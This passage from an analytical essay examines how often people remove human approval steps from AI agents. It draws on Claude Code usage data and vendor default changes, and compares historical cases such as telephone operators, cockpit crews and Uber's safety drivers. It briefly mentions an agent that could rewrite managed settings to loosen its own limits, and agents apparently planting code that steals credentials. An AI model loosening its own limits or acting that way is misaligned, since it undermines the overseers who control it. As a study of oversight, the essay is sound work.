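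Plans may contain more to object to, and rejecting one may be an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the gap does not prove that people read plans 13 times as carefully. Plan review also cannot catch a later command that departs from the plan. It may still be a better use of the reviewer's time, consistent with the finding in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that software practitioners adjust their oversight to risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

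*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention needed for a dangerous one. Yan's results show that sending fewer actions may not be enough on its own.

There is better evidence for making requests clearer, but clearer requests take longer to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the display that stated consequences raised the catch rate from 45 to 76 per cent and the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. If reading time were the only cost, the break-even error rate would rise by about a fifth, because the time doubled while the catch rate rose by only two thirds. If each review also cost $2 in delay, as at the invoice company, the break-even rate would fall by more than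 a third. Reviewers with the fuller display also rejected more harmless requests, 14 per cent compared with 8.

### Planted test cases

Many countries require airports to plant test cases, in which the screening system projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. Becker and colleagues, who note that airports use these images mainly for training and monitoring, wanted to know whether they also help people find real targets.

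In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for letters hidden among similar shapes. Adding planted targets, followed by feedback, raised detection of the other targets from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, cutting misses by about a quarter, without a significant rise in false alarms. But this took many plants, which made up a quarter of all the images. At that rate, the clerk would have to check one fake invoice for every three real ones.

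When every planted case contained the same letter, the benefit did not extend to finding the other letter. Fake duplicate invoices might therefore help the clerk spot duplicates but not forged bank details. A further experiment suggested that planted cases help by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

Other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including forced delays before answering, splitting the image into parts, and eye trackers that show people where they have not yet looked. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target removed the effect entirely, but it returned when they also had to decide whether that item was actually a target. Studies disagree about whether adding a second reader helps, and doing so doubles the labour. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*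 found that planted cases did not improve detection over double reading.

Planted cases also let the company measure the clerk's catch rate, even if they do little to keep her attentive. The company cannot learn that rate from her ordinary work, because it never hears about many of the errors she misses. At one error in 2,000, it would also take nearly four years for her to receive 50 real errors. If the company plants 50 wrong invoices and she stops 40, it can be fairly confident that her catch rate for errors of that kind lies between about two thirds and nine tenths.

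## How often approval steps are removed from AI agents

Premise 4 is that people remove review steps in practice. At the invoice company, this could happen in four ways. The clerk might tick a box that lets the agent pay a familiar supplier without asking her again. The agent's vendor might ship an update that makes payments automatic unless the customer changes the setting back. The finance director might stop requiring approval for small invoices. Or the approval step might stay in the company's rules while the clerk clicks "pay" without opening the invoice.

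No person checks the payment in any of these cases, but the cases support different conclusions. A clerk who ticks the box has chosen to give up a step they could have kept. A new default reflects the seller's preference and also affects customers who never thought about the matter. The director's decision binds clerks who would rather have kept checking. If the clerk clicks without reading, the company's records will still show that a person approved every payment.

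### Users who switch approval off

Most of the public data are about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". Users who found the approval requests tiresome could auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking.

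Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users removed approval steps between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve, which removes all manual approval, in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default and users had to turn it off themselves, so the figures are good evidence that many people want fewer approval requests.

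These figures are weaker evidence that experience changes people's minds. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, including weekends. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. They still left full auto-approve off in more than half of their sessions.

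In August 2026 Anthropic published further figures on users' settings. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission checks. 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 62 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts someone who clicked once the same as someone who never approves anything. The 25 per cent figure is more informative, but it counts sessions, so a person who opens ten a day counts ten times as much as a person who opens one. Some of those sessions may also have run on isolated machines, the only place where Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends using bypass mode. An agent can do little damage there, so approving each of its commands would mostly waste time.

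Users can also remove approvals piecemeal. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written an "allow rule", which lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking for approval. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code the agent gives it. Such a rule lets the agent do almost anything, though a user may think it permits only one harmless tool.

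Anthropic's wording is ambiguous about whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all these users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all these users, 48 per cent had given the agent a way to run nearly any code without asking. If they are shares of only those with rules, the figure is about 24 per cent. Either figure fits the objection that small, reasonable-looking permissions add up to a large one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

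### Approving less and interrupting more

A person who no longer approves actions can still watch the agent and interrupt it. In the February study, people who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions are spread randomly across turns, new users would interrupt at least once in about 19 per cent of such sessions, and experienced users in about 31 per cent.

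Anthropic interprets the rise as a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong. Similarly, the clerk at the invoice company might stop opening each payment, watch the day's list instead, and halt the agent when it starts paying last month's invoices again. She might even notice a pattern she would have missed reading one invoice at a time.

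It is less clear how many interruptions are oversight. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 per cent, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17 per cent they stopped it because it was slow, had frozen or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent they already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they didn't watch the agent more closely.

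Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. All users can interrupt less over time because the agent has improved, even if experienced users still interrupt more than beginners do.

Interruption also works only if the user has time to act. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and each prompt leads to about ten actions on average. A watchful user can stop an agent that is spending an hour on the wrong design, but will rarely be quick enough to stop a single command that deletes a database. Nor can the clerk recall a transfer that has already left the bank.

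Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but the reasoning is sound for work that people can inspect before it does harm. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test, compare and review it before release. If the user misses a mistake while the agent is working, a colleague may still find it before the code is merged. A payment agent's work gets no such later review unless the company adds one, perhaps by holding transfers for a day.

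Users also delegate some kinds of decisions more than others. For its study of expertise, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and had a model attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Approval requests in Claude Code mostly concern execution, so a user who switches them off gives up a veto over choices she mostly left to the agent already.

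The same study found that people who knew more about a task let the agent do more between instructions. A typical novice prompt led to about 5 actions, and a typical expert prompt to about 12. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success verified by evidence such as passing tests, so long unsupervised stretches are not necessarily a sign of carelessness. But a model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and the study could not determine whether anyone later used the code.

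### Agents that other companies build

Claude Code is one product, used mostly for one kind of work, so Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through other software, such as running a search or sending a message. Anthropic used Claude to assess, from the context of each call, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action.

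| Estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Some human involvement, simplest goals | 87% |
| Some human involvement, complex goals | 67% |
| Human in the loop in some way, all goals | 73% |
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| Irreversible | 0.8% |

The 73 per cent includes actions with any apparent human involvement, not just those a person approved, so it is a much looser measure than the strict sense of "human in the loop". When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. These bounds apply only to involvement Anthropic can see, and a customer may review the agent's work later in a separate system.

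Human involvement probably falls as tasks become more complex because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. A person can easily approve the one edit that fixes a typo, but writing a compiler may take thousands of actions. Anthropic adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Both explanations fit the argument that usefulness drives delegation. But the figures compare different tasks in the same period, so they are not evidence that anyone removed an approval step, and many of these agents may never have had one.

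The 0.8 per cent of calls that Claude judged irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, amount to about 8,000 in the sample. It is unclear how many of these a person saw first, because the 27 per cent of calls without apparent human involvement could include all of them or none. Counting individual calls also gives most weight to agents that take many small steps. A coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as an agent that sends one payment. The share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could therefore be far above 0.8 per cent.

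Software development made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates this gap, because the other fields together made up about as many calls as software.

Some examples from outside software suggest that people give AI agents less autonomy for riskier actions. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 and 3.2. Sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy.

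The break-even rule predicts this pattern, because a larger loss justifies more review. But Anthropic chose these groups as extremes, and other groups fit the pattern less well. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Agents planting hidden code to steal login credentials scored high on both measures, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic believes many of these cases were security tests.

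There is less evidence from other vendors. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Anthropic had an outside firm test both in July 2026, alongside its own auto and bypass modes. OpenAI evidently expects some customers to want fewer approvals, but offering these modes doesn't show how many people use them.

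### A vendor that changed the default

When Claude Code's auto mode launched in March 2026, users on Team plans could use it only after an administrator approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Less than five months later, auto mode was the default on those plans, and anyone who wanted to approve actions by hand had to change the setting.

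| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic launches auto mode as a preview |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September | A new version makes it the default for terminal and code-editor sessions, with no stated limit by plan |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week |
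| 4 November | A set-up tool gives newly created agents an automated check unless the developer asks for none |

The default for large organisations is less clear. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers, and planned to make it their default within about a month. According to its documentation, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, which Aleinikov (2026) was already describing on 28 September in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Yet in October, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations. The two statements are consistent if the October one is about Claude's other apps, which seems more likely. Administrators can also set a different default or turn auto mode off.

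The new default affected users differently. For someone who had been approving each command, automated review replaced human review. Someone who had allowed every Python command got more checking, because auto mode sets aside such broad rules. Someone who had chosen bypass mode as the default might see a one-time offer to switch, but could keep using bypass mode. All three now delegate, in that no person approves most actions, but only the first gave up human approval because of the change.

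Making auto mode the default in August also made usage figures harder to interpret. Before then, people who auto-approved had chosen to do so. Now a session in auto mode may mean only that the user never opened the settings. The share of users who switch back to manual approval would be a better measure of what people want. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on most plans for the extra computing that the automated reviewer needs, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

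*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer, rather than an inevitable result of its capability. Data from Claude Code partly support this. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Turn length grew smoothly across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain the growth. The August switch was plainly a decision. Premise 4 requires only that developers and users keep choosing to delegate, not that delegation be inevitable. In this case, the vendor's commercial interest and the users' impatience both favoured delegation.

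### Small changes to the rules

Vendors also add and remove approval steps in routine updates, which attract less press coverage than defaults do. On 3 November 2026, according to Anthropic's change log for Claude Code, the company added a check that asked users before a web or shell action sent their account's email address over the network. Six days later it narrowed the check so that scheduled runs would not stop to wait for an answer. Claude Code now refuses one suspicious kind of shell command and no longer asks about the rest. The same day, Anthropic began letting a session in its desktop app send 20 messages to the user's other sessions, up from 10, before it waits for the user to type.

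Some updates add approval steps. On 30 October, Anthropic made Claude Code require approval before its file tools edit the local copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings. The step is sensible because an agent that could rewrite those settings might loosen its own limits.

Another update removes approval steps without delegating any decisions to the agent. Since 6 November, users can choose a setting that automatically denies any action that would otherwise need permission, and the agent continues with its other work. At the invoice company, the equivalent would be an agent that pays approved suppliers and skips all others. The clerk would no longer have to answer requests, but the agent could do less than when she could approve them. A fall in approval requests is therefore poor evidence of growing AI power unless one also knows what happens to the actions that used to need approval.

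### Organisations that drop a sign-off

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, across every function. Their agents connect to systems for sales, customer support and company data. In its software teams, an agent picks up a task, researches it and writes the code, pausing for a person only when it needs context it can't find. A manager there told Vorwerck that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours at a time.

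Other companies have dropped approvals during an agent's work but kept one at the end. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro also keeps a final review. These companies have delegated many small decisions to agents, but a person still decides whether the result takes effect.

Pressure for these changes came partly from employees. Engineers at Nuro hated sitting through approval requests, but the company thought letting them skip the checks entirely was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode existed, the engineer Kai Zhou began building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Anthropic reports that engineers at Gusto were growing tired of permission requests and moving towards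 bypassing the checks altogether, so the company adopted auto mode to stop this. Managers there seem to have been choosing between an automated reviewer and no reviewer, since their engineers were already giving up on manual approval.

Anthropic selected all four companies as success stories, so they show that organisations can work this way but not how many do. The study of a software company by He and colleagues gives better evidence about the final sign-off, because it followed the same organisation over time. As that company's output surged, human review of finished changes, which Adobe and Nuro kept, became less common.

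### Sign-offs that nobody performs

After the surge, people at that company still reviewed 68 per cent of code changes. They left written comments on only about 21 per cent of all changes and approved roughly 47 per cent without comment. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, while others may have approved it without reading it.

If every comment reflected real attention but every silent approval was careless, the share of changes that received a genuine review fell from 39 per cent before the surge to 21 per cent. If every silent approval was careful, the share fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Nobody can tell from the approvals alone where between 21 and 68 per cent the company's share ended up.

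The same uncertainty affects permission requests. Auto mode, the new default, replaced an approval step that provided almost no scrutiny if ordinary users were as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers, but more if they were much more careful. A company can plant test cases to measure how careful its own staff are, but only before it removes the step, while they are still reviewing requests.

### Approvals that people keep

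Even enthusiasts keep some decisions for themselves. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding, but he switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him, and he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he dislikes having Claude act for him when he is "communicating with another person".

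Neither man describes a large financial risk. A clumsy code review costs little, and the sender can apologise for a bad message. They seem to be protecting their relationships with colleagues. Damage to those relationships is hard to price, but people apparently take it into account. This is mild evidence that people don't always choose convenience, although both men chose to be stricter than company policy required, and a colleague could choose differently.

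Claude Code itself also retains some approval steps. No mode automatically approves the deletion of critical folders or the use of tools that an organisation has marked as needing permission. However, a user in bypass mode can turn off the request for dangerous deletions, according to the documentation.

### How much approval has gone

A reasonable lower estimate is that in mid-2026, nobody approved individual actions in 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions. The true share was probably higher, because many users who started in the default mode had rules that allowed almost any code to run. The figure for those users cannot simply be added to the 25 per cent, since it counts people and the 25 per cent counts sessions, and some people will be in both. The share must have grown further since the default changed in August if most users kept the new one, as people generally do with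 software, but the size of the increase depends on how many switched back.

These figures also exclude runs that no user attends, such as scheduled jobs and scripts. Anthropic calls this non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity". Nobody is present to approve actions during these runs, so developers must allow or deny them in advance. Including these runs would lower the share of actions that a person approves, but it would not show that anyone had removed an approval step, because these runs never had one.

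In early 2026, at least 27 per cent of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built showed no visible human involvement. We have no earlier figure for comparison, so this measures how much people have delegated, not how many approval steps they have removed. The difference matters for premise 4 because, if companies mostly design new agents without approval steps, control passes to AI and no step is removed that a regulator or a worried employee could notice.

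Premise 4 is therefore well supported for the approval of individual commands in coding agents. The evidence that people also drop the final sign-off comes mainly from one company and from open-source projects. There is too little evidence to estimate how much approval people have removed from agents that handle payments, legal work or medical decisions. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in those fields, because checking an agent's answer there can take as much expertise as producing it. But the need for expertise also makes each review more expensive, which is a reason to drop it under the break-even rule.

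## Human operators replaced by automation, and those who stayed

The figures on coding agents cover about a year. People who expect review steps to disappear often cite the longer record of older machines. They usually say that elevators, telephone exchanges and airliners once needed more people to operate them, and that those people left once automation proved reliable. If they are right, premise 4 describes a pattern much older than AI.

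But the usual account mixes two kinds of job. An elevator operator did the work herself until a machine took it over. The safety driver in a self-driving car checks work that the machine already does, much as the clerk at the invoice company does. Only the safety driver's job is a review step, so it bears most directly on premise 4. Airliner cockpits have had both kinds of job. The flight engineer looked after the engines and other systems, while the two pilots checked each other.

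| Role | When a machine could do the work | What happened to the role |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator operator | About 1900 | Disappeared, mostly from the 1950s |
| Telephone operator (local calls) | Invented in 1889, as good as people by about 1917 | AT&T replaced it exchange by exchange from 1919 to 1978 |
| Third member of an airliner's crew | Two-person jets flew in the US from 1965 | A presidential task force found it unnecessary in 1981 |
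| Second airline pilot | Not yet demonstrated | Regulators still require it |
| Second operator in Uber's test cars | Not yet demonstrated | Uber removed it about five months before a fatal crash in 2018 |

### Elevator operators

An elevator operator started and stopped the car, lined it up with the floor and worked the doors. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* cites an NPR account that automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable using them. GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today* reports that most new elevators still needed an operator in 1950, but nearly all new ones were automatic by 1959. These are popular accounts, so the dates are rough. Early automatic elevators may also have been slower or less safe than later ones, so public distrust may explain only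 part of the delay.

In September 1945, New York's elevator operators and other building workers went on strike, and many office workers could not get to their desks. The strike gave landlords a reason to want automatic elevators even if the machines were no better than before, and popular histories often treat it as the turning point in their adoption. But if most new elevators still had operators five years later, landlords did not rush to switch.

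Automatic elevators came to rely on several devices in place of the operator. Interlocks keep the car from moving while a door is open, and passengers have a stop button and a telephone for calling help. A person still answers the telephone, but one person can serve hundreds of elevators because passengers call only when something is wrong.

### Telephone operators

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century, and by the 1920s operators made up over half its workforce. When a caller picked up the receiver, a light came on at the exchange and an operator asked for the number. For most local calls, she then passed the request to a second operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket.

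Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and redirected Strowger's calls. AT&T replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why automation took nearly 90 years.

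For its first three decades, automatic telephone equipment was not good enough to replace operators. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. By about 1917 the equipment could match operators on speed and errors, and AT&T recommended it for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the conversion took almost four more decades to complete.

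The delay was partly because AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, billing and prices on the assumption that a person would connect each call. In large cities, for example, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but the dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also had to rewire exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, and teach millions of customers to dial.

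Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a simple model. A firm carries out several activities, and each of them combines its own task with one shared task, which for AT&T was connecting calls. A machine that takes over either task saves α/2 per activity. The firm also saves β whenever the same method, human or mechanical, handles both tasks. The cost of each activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do both tasks
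- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The cost is 0.80 with people, 0.85 if the firm automates only the shared task, and 0.50 if it automates everything. Although the machine is cheaper than the operator, installing it without changing the other tasks raises the total cost. Automating everything cuts the total by more than a third, but the firm has to pay for every change at once, so it needs enough customers to justify the investment.

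City size explains much of the remaining delay. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can form over a billion pairs. Large cities therefore needed more operators per call as they grew, while a small town could manage with a few. AT&T mechanised the large cities first, and smaller places followed as the equipment improved or the towns grew. Some of its small rural competitors had adopted Strowger's switch much earlier because they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. Cost could explain both patterns.

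Union representatives opposed the change in congressional hearings, and newspapers reported the job losses, but dial service continued to spread. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the switch to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half in cities of up to 100,000 people. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and the companies hired more clerks and mechanics. A person could still help callers who had trouble, but nobody had to handle the calls that went through normally.

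The invoice company's approval step may be tied to other work in a similar way. If the auditor relies on the clerk's signature and suppliers call the clerk about late payments, the company must make other arrangements for both before it can do without her approval. This would probably take less time than the change did at AT&T, which had to replace the telephone in every home. An AI agent can use the same files and software as the clerk, and a vendor can remove an approval request with an update, as Anthropic did when it changed Claude Code's default.

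### The third seat in the cockpit

In aviation, regulators added a crew member before they let airlines remove one. After several accidents involving four-engine airliners, President Truman appointed a safety board in 1947, and hearings on crew size followed. Most manufacturers opposed adding a third person, and some had designed their large aircraft for a crew of two. In 1948 the government still required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

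The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule in 1965 with a test based on the crew's workload, and approved two jets for crews of two that year. It approved the Boeing 737 for two in 1967. The pilots' union still wanted a third person in the 737, and the dispute went to arbitration airline by airline. In 1970 arbitrators required United to use three. A year later, another arbitrator let Aloha fly with two because it operated in light traffic and fair weather. Wien, an Alaskan airline, had to use three until 1979, when a strike over the issue ended with an agreement on two. After that, only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. They all flew the 737, so its reliability cannot explain why their crews differed in size.

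The dispute reached a crisis when the FAA certified a larger jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two in 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, President Reagan appointed a task force the next year after an agreement with the pilots' union averted a walkout. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) concluded that two people could fly the aircraft safely and that safety did not justify a third. They expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

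By then, jets with two-person crews made 42 per cent of American airline departures, so the task force could compare two-person and three-person crews in normal service. It counted 230 accidents involving American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. In 74 of them, investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
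| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the top row comes mainly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. Two-person crews had slightly fewer crew-related accidents per departure, and three-person crews had fewer per hour, partly because their flights were longer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

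The data could rule out a very large benefit from the third person but not a modest one. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With numbers this small, a rough 95 per cent interval for the two-person accident rate per departure runs from half the three-person rate to nearly 40 per cent above it.

Other evidence was just as hard to interpret. Among near-collisions that three-person crews reported and saw in time to avoid, the third person spotted the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. This does not show that the third person was needed, because if three people watch equally well, each will be first about a third of the time, and one of the others might have seen the aircraft a moment later.

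A Boeing study favoured crews of two, while analyses by the pilots' union favoured three. The FAA had also found fewer accidents with crews of two. When the task force reapplied the FAA's own rules for excluding accidents unrelated to the crew, it removed 50 that the FAA had kept, and the result slightly favoured crews of three. McLucas and colleagues noticed that individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

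They accepted two-person crews largely because such crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years with no clear sign of harm. They also expected the new aircraft to have more backup systems and clearer displays, and recommended collision-avoidance equipment and fewer distractions for the crew. The two pilots could still check each other's work.

### The second pilot

Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked Europe's aviation regulator to look into smaller crews, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The article cites a Reuters report that Airbus and Cathay Pacific hoped to use smaller crews on long-haul flights by 2025. Supporters argue that little happens during the cruise and that airlines could save on salaries and training.

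The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research that included a survey of pilots and two flight simulator experiments. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) describe what a second pilot does that current equipment cannot. In one simulated emergency, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. They write that software might check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

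A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill, which a simulation study suggested takes 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues judged existing sensors less reliable at this than a second pilot. The sleeping pilot is a poor substitute, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, and the proposed periods of flying alone would last two to two and a half hours.

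EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls for part of a flight is as safe as having two throughout. It said it could reconsider if new cockpit technology proved beneficial in two-pilot flights. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, cites this finding in a paper that goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. The federation has an interest in keeping pilots employed, but EASA's more cautious conclusion does not depend on the federation's argument.

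The American task force approved the smaller crew and EASA did not, though neither had conclusive evidence. One reason is that two-person jets had been flying for years by 1981, whereas airlines have no comparable record of leaving one pilot alone for hours while the other sleeps. Removing the flight engineer also left two pilots to check each other, while a lone pilot has no one to check her. Finally, EASA asked whether the smaller crew had proved equally safe, while the task force asked partly whether a third person would make flying safer. When the data are too limited to show a difference, the answer to both questions is no, which means keeping the second pilot under EASA's question and removing the flight engineer under the task force's.

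The labour saving may be smaller than supporters hope. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from longer duty periods, because they assumed existing limits on pilots' flying time would stay. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and governments would have to change the law. *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that British law requires two pilots on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kilograms.

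Regulators can also bring a second pilot back. Since 1984, the FAA had granted exemptions that let some pilots fly alone in Citation business jets certified for a crew of two, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). In September 2026 it stopped issuing these exemptions and announced it would withdraw the existing ones. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that an FAA review found missing records, falsified checks of pilots' skills and training that broke the rules.

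The FAA also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of related Citation models flown by one pilot. That comparison does not show what a second pilot would have prevented, because both groups flew without one. The stronger reason for the reversal is that the FAA had accepted special training and testing in place of a second pilot, and many of the people responsible for these did not carry them out properly. A company that drops a review step on condition that someone audits the results also risks the audits not being done properly.

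### Safety drivers

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 35 centimetres away.

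Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Streetsblog USA. The test cars' record does not suggest that they were reliable enough to justify the change. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane, and in another the driver had to take control to avoid a head-on crash.

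Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which was incompatible with Uber's own system, and so relied even more on the operator. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also faulted the company for doing too little about automation complacency. A second operator could have noticed the phone, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the death.

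The Nation Thailand reports that the NTSB recommended that states require companies to plan for inattentive operators before testing on public roads. It also recommended that federal officials assess whether those plans include adequate monitoring of the operators. Such monitoring makes human review safer but more expensive.

No test fleet can drive enough miles to show from deaths alone that its cars are safe without a safety driver. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be confident that its cars were safer than that. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before its cars had driven that far. It has argued that its cars are safe largely by comparing them with human drivers on more common events,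 such as crashes that cause injuries. This is sensible, but it assumes that a system with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer fatal ones.

Waymo also employs remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot interpret a scene. Like the person who answers an elevator's emergency telephone, they can serve many machines because they do not watch each one all the time. But a car contacts them only when its software detects a problem. A safety driver who is paying attention can also step in when the software makes a mistake it has not detected.

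### Whether reliability set the date

Of these cases, AT&T's best fits the usual account, in which automation replaces people once it is reliable enough, but reliability explains only when the change began. The company would not use automatic switching until it matched the operators, and cost and the other work connected to switching then determined how long the rest of the network took to convert. Contracts and arbitrators' rulings determined when the third crew member left the 737's cockpit. Uber removed an operator from its cars while they were still having frequent incidents.

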